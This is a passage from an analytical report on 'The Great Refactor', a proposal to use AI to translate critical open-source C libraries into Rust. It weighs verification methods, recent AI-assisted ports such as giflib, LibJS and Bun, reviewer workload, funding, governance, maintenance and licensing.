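Only a proof of equivalence could cover every input. The kirancodes.me post objects that Rust has no complete formal definition, so there is nothing to prove equivalence against. Galois's second tool, CLEAR, avoids this problem by comparing the programs in LLVM, an intermediate form to which compilers can reduce both C and Rust, using a formal definition of LLVM. The team is still building it. CLEAR is also meant to handle concurrent programs, which are hard to check with ordinary tests because their results can depend on timing. A translation proven equivalent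 would still contain the original program's logic errors, such as the command injection in Exim.

Human reviewers can judge whether the code is readable and whether a change in behaviour is acceptable. They are less good at spotting one wrong comparison among 116,000 lines, a mistake that only a crash revealed in Intel's experiment.

### Google's rewrite of giflib

Google's translation of giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images, is the closest match to what the proposal has in mind. According to its website, giflib dates from 1989 and is "very mature, stable" code that runs in browsers, phones, games consoles and probably cash machines. The project also asks for better regression tests, which show whether a change has broken something. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the rewrite as a way to remove memory-safety bugs from dependencies like this one.

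*谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) gives the fullest account. Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave Gemini about 3,000 lines of C and asked for Rust with the same external interface, so that existing programs could use it without changes. The first version needed human corrections, mostly to the ownership and lifetimes of data behind pointers, especially where Rust and C code met. Gemini then fixed the remaining differences between the Rust and C versions as tests exposed them.

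The engineers decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and required identical output down to the last bit. They also ran a fuzzer for six days and 200 million iterations. This turned up two faults in the old C code: a mishandled edge case in decompression and a write outside a block of memory. Outside researchers later reported the second fault, now listed in the NVD as *CVE-2026-26740*, a buffer overflow that can crash a program. The flaw did not affect Google because it had already switched to Rust in production. An earlier patch had introduced the overflow, which fits Google's finding that memory-safety bugs are concentrated in recently changed code.

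The Rust version ran about as fast as the C. It also let Google remove the sandbox that had isolated image decoding, which shortened the slowest responses. Removing the sandbox also gave up some protection, because a sandbox limits the damage from bugs that Rust does not prevent. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still require human oversight.

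This is good evidence that small parsers with few tests are suitable targets. But GIF decoding is unusually easy to check, because a given file always produces the same picture and GIFs are plentiful. A library for an obscure file format would not have 30 million example files to test against. Network code is even harder to check, because its behaviour depends on earlier messages and timing.

### Larger ports

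Programmers have moved much bigger programs to Rust in 2026, though mostly under better conditions. In February the developer Andreas Kling ported part of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird browser, from C++. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes Kling's account. Kling steered Claude Code and Codex through hundreds of small prompts and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, which would have taken several months by hand. The new code had to produce the same output as the old, byte for byte, and Kling found no regressions. LibJS also has test262, a very thorough public test suite for JavaScript. Few C libraries have tests that good, but the byte-for-byte comparison would work for many parsers.

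Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside the browser, moved to Rust from Zig, which, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In a July post, Bun (2026) lists the memory bugs that prompted the change, including several use-after-free errors. They occurred even though the team ran a memory-error detector on every change and a fuzzer around the clock. The port's author, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), AI agents ported 535,000 lines in 11 days. Sumner knew the program intimately and had a large test suite, and The Great Refactor's staff would have neither advantage with most of their libraries.

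GitHub's port of the runtime behind its Copilot coding agent was larger still. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, reports 800,000 lines of production Rust and writes that such a rewrite was unaffordable before AI agents. Botmonster Tech reports that it took three months. Because GitHub was rewriting its own product, it could decide which changes in behaviour were acceptable, whereas someone translating another project's library has to ask its maintainers.

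Among old C libraries, the nearest large example is curl. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, curl's maintainer Stenberg (2026) discusses two AI rewrites, one of which reportedly cost $8,600. Stenberg is unimpressed because curl has excellent documentation, thousands of test cases and years of presence in AI training data, and argues that writing code once was never the hard part of software. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, draws a similar lesson from Anthropic's port of a major service from Python, where proving that the new code worked was harder than generating it.

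A rewrite can also introduce new vulnerabilities. Botmonster Tech reports that Ubuntu's Rust versions of basic commands such as `cp` and `rm` have drawn 44 security advisories. None involved memory bugs, which Rust is meant to prevent.

### Can 15 people check 100 million lines?

The proposal budgets for 15 Rust engineers to validate translations. Each would have to validate about 1.3 million lines a year for five years. That is 5,300 lines every working day, or one every five and a half seconds for eight hours. At that rate, an engineer would spend little more than half a day on a library the size of giflib.

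| Project | Lines | Time | Lines a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibJS, one developer | 25,000 | 2 weeks | 2,500 |
| The Great Refactor, each reviewer | 6.7 million | 5 years | 5,300 |
| Copilot runtime, whole project | 800,000 | 3 months | 12,300 |
| Henriksson's packages | 700,000 | 11 weeks | 12,700 |
| Bun | 535,000 | 11 days | 48,600 |

The daily figures assume five-day weeks, except Bun's, which count all 11 days. Kling worked at about half the rate the proposal requires, even though he knew the code and had excellent tests. The faster projects show that 5,300 lines a day is possible, but nobody carefully reads 48,600 lines in a day. At such speeds, people have to rely on automated checks and closely review only part of the code.

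That could work for memory safety, because the compiler already checks the safe parts. If 4% of the translated code were unsafe Rust, as in Android, each reviewer would read about 210 unsafe lines a day, which is manageable. The share might be higher, since a library that C programs can still call needs unsafe code at the boundary. But errors in what the program does can be anywhere in the code, and the plan relies almost entirely on automated tests to catch them.

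In December 2025 the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt set a goal of one million lines per engineer per month, nine times the proposal's rate. The Register ran the headline "Microsoft wants to replace all its C and C++ code by 2030", which Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* cites. Hunt then clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust. His figure is a target, so it is weak evidence of what reviewers can do today.

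The AI budget of five cents a line looks more likely to be enough. Intel paid $2,500 for its large translation, which is about 55 cents for each of 4,600 items, or 2.3 cents a line. AI-written tests at $13.20 a library would add 1.3 cents a line for a library of 1,000 lines. That would leave about 1.4 cents a line for repairs, but not enough for many failed attempts or much redesign. Even if the true cost were three times the budget, the project would need only another $10 million, so the shortage of reviewers is the more serious problem.

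### The bet on general models

Bradley and Sastry advise against spending heavily on specialised translation tools because they expect general models to keep improving. So far they have been largely right. In Intel's tests without feedback, replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the number of fully successful projects from 63 to 73. Feedback from tests added seven projects for GPT-5.4 but only two for Claude Sonnet 4.6. LibJS and Bun also relied on general-purpose models, and Google has since moved on to harder code. iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that agents are rewriting Google's Zircon operating-system kernel in Rust. *Google родил терминатора для переписывания легаси* (Antipov, 2026) puts the size of that job at 800,000 lines.

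In the April talk *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) says that mass rewrites of open-source software would remain out of reach if AI progress levelled off. If AI made software work 10 to 100 times faster, the switch to memory safety might be complete by about 2035 instead of 2060. AI progress has not levelled off since then, but even the optimistic date is five years after the proposal's deadline.

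Henriksson's experience is a partial exception, because general models needed special tools to keep track of a program's structure. But Claude wrote those tools, so they were hardly the costly investment that Bradley and Sastry warn against.

The bet is weaker for checking the result. A better model will make fewer mistakes, but it can't supply a collection of real input files, reproduce an unusual device or determine which old bugs users depend on. Bradley and Sastry would do well to assign more of their 15 Rust engineers to the planned validation system. An engineer who builds a good differential test for a family of parsers will probably catch more errors than one who tries to read 5,300 lines a day.

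## Who would run it, who would use it and how it was received

Bradley and Sastry want a focused research organization (FRO) to run the project. An FRO is a nonprofit with a full-time team that works for a limited time towards one defined technical goal. They give two successful examples: FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, and the Lean FRO, which develops a programming language for computer-checked proofs.

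The Great Refactor proposes a focused research organisation (FRO) because it could take private money, change direction as AI improves and use its independence to attract good people. The alternatives considered were another DARPA project, a new team inside government, and a federally funded research and development centre, which is an outside institution that does long-term work for a government agency. The hiring argument is convincing, since the budget allows up to $500,000 a year for an AI engineer and civil service pay stops far below that. Flexibility matters too, because AI translation moved quickly from small programs to very large ones in 2026.

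An FRO's limited lifetime suits the project less well. In May IFP (2026) announced another FRO from *The Launch Sequence*, Deliverome Bio, which plans to produce data for five years on how to deliver medicines to particular cells. A published dataset stays useful after its makers leave, but a software library needs someone to keep fixing it, so a permanent institution would suit that work better. The same update points to an essay by Jordi Cabana, who argues that enthusiasts for new research institutions overlook America's national laboratories, which he calls "the original FROs". Cabana was not discussing this project, but most of those laboratories are federally funded research centres, the model that Bradley and Sastry rejected.

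### Who would pay

Bradley and Sastry are inconsistent about the government's share. In their summary, they ask the US government for the whole $100 million. In their list of recommended actions, they ask for $50–75 million over five years from DARPA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) or a new initiative across several agencies. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon would contribute 30–40% of the total. Under the detailed budget, that is $29–39 million, which leaves $59–69 million for the government, within the $50–75 million range.

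The government could release its money as the project reaches milestones, such as securing code that government software depends on. Bradley and Sastry also want federal purchasing guidelines to favour memory-safe software. This may be their most cost-effective request, because it would give suppliers a reason to switch even where the project had not translated any code.

The companies have since put money into patching. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint effort to fix and disclose flaws in critical open-source software. Its members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation says the founding members are committing engineers and funding, and a shared team will respond to security incidents. So competitors will sometimes jointly fund security for code they all use, which weakens the claim that market forces cannot solve the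 problem. The companies might see translating code into Rust as the next step, or as competition for the same engineers.

Voluntary donations are much smaller. The Open Source Pledge asks companies to give open-source maintainers $2,000 a year for every developer they employ. Vlad Miricioiu, who works on the pledge, says in RedMonk's *Vlad Miricioiu on the Software Stewardship Lab* (2026) that it has raised $7.2 million in about two years. The Great Refactor would need four to five times that amount from industry.

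### Who would choose the libraries

The organisation's staff would rank libraries using the criteria in the roadmap, but its funders would have a lot of influence. Bradley and Sastry propose an advisory board with members from the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the Defense Department and industry, to ensure the work "targets national security priorities". Milestones would favour libraries the government uses, and companies would presumably push for the ones in their own products. Such influence is hard to reconcile with the independence that was supposed to be a reason for choosing an FRO.

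The proposed board has no seat for open-source maintainers or Linux distributions, although the project cannot succeed without them. The NSA's seat may discourage some of them, because the agency exploits software flaws as well as helping to fix them. The WannaCry ransomware spread using an exploit that security researchers widely attribute to the NSA.

CISA's seat may also be less useful than expected, because Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led the agency's Secure by Design campaign, have left. The campaign persuaded hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*, reports that they are continuing the work independently. The board could invite them directly.

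Better data on which code needs securing is becoming available. Lagonsin (2026), in *&Truth launches Atlas map of open-source C verification*, describes an interactive map of more than 100 million lines of C in over 3,000 codebases. It shows how the codebases depend on one another and which have mathematical proofs of correctness. But Miricioiu told RedMonk that programs often contain compiled copies of other code that no dependency list records, and that it is hard to tell which projects still have an active maintainer. The Great Refactor's team would most want to find neglected libraries, so it would have to examine compiled software as well as published dependency lists.

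Companies that pay would get early access to the libraries they rely on. That gives them a reason to contribute rather than wait for others to pay, and they could test a translation on far more real data than a nonprofit has. Bradley and Sastry do not say how long everyone else would wait. A long delay could be dangerous, because comparing the Rust and C versions sometimes exposes a flaw in the C, as it did with giflib. Paying companies would then have the safe version while everyone else ran code with a flaw that more and more people knew about. It would be better to publish the code immediately and offer funders help with switching.

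The organisation could not enforce a delay in the public release of some libraries. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers much open-source software, lets anyone who receives a program pass it on. A company with early access to a translated GPL library could legally publish it the same day.

### Progress since publication

IFP reopened *The Launch Sequence* to new pitches in January 2026. In its call for proposals, it reported that Bradley had grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a nonprofit, but it did not name the other funders or give an amount (IFP, 2026). The nonprofit's stated purpose is to "eliminate memory safety vulnerabilities in open-source code & critical infrastructure", which could include methods other than translation into Rust.

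Nobody appears to have announced an organisation, a federal grant or a first translated library since then, but funding for broadly similar projects has grown. According to IFP, another *Launch Sequence* proposal inspired a billion-dollar NSF programme, and the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience (preparing for the risks of AI). Neither is specifically for The Great Refactor.

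If the organisation opened in January 2027, the delay would leave it three years to reach its target of 100 million lines before 2030. Its 15 Rust engineers would each have to validate about 8,900 lines every working day, up from 5,300 under the original five-year budget.

### Getting a library into use

A C program expects a library to offer certain functions and to arrange data in memory in a certain way. If the Rust version matches all of this, existing programs can use it without changes. Translators usually achieve this with a thin wrapper around the new code. For a library that calculates checksums, it might look like this:

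```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn checksum(data: *const u8, len: usize) -> u32 {
    let bytes = unsafe { std::slice::from_raw_parts(data, len) };
    checksum_safe(bytes)
}
```

The first line preserves the function's name so that C programs can link to it, and `extern "C"` makes it accept arguments the way C passes them. The wrapper then combines the address and the length into a slice, and the rest of the code can be safe Rust. But the wrapper can't check the length, so if the calling program passes one that is too large, the Rust code will read past the end of the data just as the C code did. Translating a library removes the memory-safety bugs inside it, but not those in the programs that call it.

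A project can also replace its code piece by piece behind the same interface. A reader of the Linux news site LWN gives the example of librsvg, a library that draws SVG images, in a reply to cyperpunks (2025) in *Better idea*. Gradual conversion lets maintainers check each part and learn Rust along the way, but it needs a maintainer who wants to do it.

If a library's maintainers agree to a translation, the new version can take over the library's name and release process, and most users will receive it as an ordinary update. If they refuse, the organisation has to publish a fork, a separate version with its own maintainers. The fork's maintainers would have to copy every later fix and feature from the C version and persuade users to trust them.

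Maintainers have good reasons to hesitate, because they would become responsible for code they did not write, in a language they may not know. Bradley and Sastry list the shortage of Rust expertise as a risk. The shortage is real, but they quote a claim by the outsourcing company BairesDev that C++ programmers outnumber Rust programmers a thousand to one, which can't be right because it would leave only a few thousand Rust programmers in the world. Bradley and Sastry propose to approach maintainers early and help them with the migration.

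The budget for working with maintainers is thin. Developer-relations staff and grants to maintainers would get $17 million, or 17% of the total. If the project covered 700 libraries, each of the five developer-relations staff would have to handle 28 new ones a year. If the libraries were as small as the average codebase on &Truth's map, the project would cover about 3,000. Each person would then have two working days per library, and winning over one sceptical volunteer could easily take longer than that.

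Linux distributions offer a faster route, because most Linux users get their software from a distribution such as Ubuntu or Debian and rarely change its defaults. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) reports that Ubuntu made sudo-rs, a Rust version of the command that grants administrator rights, its default in late 2025. According to Botmonster Tech, Ubuntu also uses Rust versions of the basic commands `cp`, `mv` and `rm` from release 26.10. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is now paying for a PhD at the University of Bristol on automatically translating C into Rust for Ubuntu's security tools (Daws, 2026, *Canonical backs Bristol PhD to automate C to Rust translation*), so at least one large distributor would probably welcome good translations.

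Ubuntu's experience is also a warning. The 44 security advisories for its Rust tools, none of them for memory bugs, fit Linux creator Linus Torvalds's view that Rust will not fix logic errors. The number alone does not show that users are worse off, since that also depends on how serious the flaws were and how hard people looked for them. But developers have had decades to fix logic errors in the old C tools.

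Even a default does not reach programs that include their own compiled copy of the old library, and the people running those programs may not know the copy is there.

### Upkeep after the organisation closes

Rustls, an encryption library written in Rust, is an example of what long-term maintenance can involve. It received early support from Prossimo, a memory-safety project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), and from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. It later joined the Rust Foundation's Innovation Lab, which gives projects a permanent nonprofit home while leaving them in control of their plans and funding. Rustls founder Joseph Birr-Pixton describes the move as the start of a new era of sustainable maintenance, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Rust Foundation Launches Innovation Lab to Support Critical Open Source Projects*.

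A well-known library that does an important job has relied on several backers, and finding backers for hundreds of obscure parsers would be much harder. Even established groups work with small sums. ISRG's 2026 grant from Craig Newmark Philanthropies, announced by Weber-Mendez and Gran, is $100,000, which would pay for one of The Great Refactor's Rust engineers for about four months.

ISRG also has the advantage of running Let's Encrypt, a service that issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. It planned to use Hickory DNS, Rust software for looking up internet addresses, there by mid-2026. An organisation that depends on a program every day has a strong reason to keep it working. The Great Refactor would run no such service, so before it closed it would need to find a committed user for each library, preferably one that could pay for upkeep.

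### The maintainability objection

Few people have commented publicly on this specific proposal. The most substantial discussion was the January 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article. *Great Refactor Initiative*, by alexmorgan, relays several of the article's interviews. Josh Triplett, a longtime member of the Rust project, expects AI-translated code to be harder for people to maintain than human-translated code. Wallach asks whether the result is idiomatic, as TRACTOR requires.

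Triplett is clearly right about the output of older transpilers. Whether the same is true of current models' output depends partly on who will maintain the code. Henriksson's rule of one Rust function for each original function makes a translation easier to check, and easier to navigate for someone who knows the old program. But a Rust programmer who has never seen the original might prefer a completely different design. Bradley and Sastry promise both continuity for existing maintainers and a better architecture, but for some libraries they will have to choose between the two.

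There is little evidence to settle the matter. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) notes that earlier studies focused on correctness and safety and left maintainability largely unexplored. It compares the output of three automatic translators with a human translation of GNU coreutils, the C programs that provide commands such as `cp`. This is the right kind of test for Triplett's objection, but the three tools do not include the coding agents used for this year's large ports.

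AI could also do much of the maintenance. Niko Matsakis, one of Rust's leading designers, argues in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (2026) that the language is a very good fit for AI agents. He is writing about Rust in general, but if he is right, agents could partly make up for the shortage of Rust programmers. A C programmer could ask an agent to change the Rust code, and the compiler would reject most memory errors in the change. The maintainer would still have to understand the change well enough to approve it.

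When IEEE Spectrum shared its article on Mastodon, one reader asked who would maintain the converted software. Without interest from maintainers, the reader wrote, the result would be "a bunch of code that no one uses and no one maintains". The reader also complained of finding no plan to involve the original maintainers, though the proposal makes working with them one of its main tasks. The worry about maintenance after the first five years is fair.

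Bradley's own forecast makes this worry more pressing. According to alexmorgan, Bradley told *IEEE Spectrum* that in five years anyone who wants a Rust version of a major library will be able to make one. That may be cautious, since someone has reportedly already rewritten curl for $8,600. If translation becomes that easy, a $100 million organisation would add little by translating more code. Its value would lie in checking the translations, persuading people to use them and arranging for their upkeep.

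### Licences and the choice of Rust

Two other objections come from wider arguments about Rust and AI rather than from responses to this proposal. The first concerns licences. Anyone who distributes a modified version of a GPL program must keep it under the GPL. Programmers who want to offer the same features on looser terms sometimes write a "clean-room" version without looking at the original code. ControlPlane Labs' *Is It Memory Safe?* argues that AI undermines this practice because the model may have seen the original during training.

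The Great Refactor could not claim to be a clean-room rewrite, because it would give the model the original source code. The obvious solution is to keep each library's existing licence for its translation. Bradley and Sastry do not discuss licensing, and they would need to settle it before approaching maintainers, some of whom chose the GPL on principle.

The other objection is that public money should not favour one programming language. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes a heated dispute between supporters of Rust and those of Fil-C, which makes existing C programs memory-safe as they run. Some of Rust's critics refuse to call it memory-safe because it allows unsafe code. Sarnacki finds much of this criticism disingenuous and would like both approaches to succeed.

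Bradley and Sastry's proposed purchasing guidelines would favour memory-safe software of any kind, which could include Java programs and perhaps C programs compiled with Fil-C, but the translation money would all go to Rust. A funder could apply the purchasing standard to the translation money too and let the organisation use Fil-C where it suits the library.
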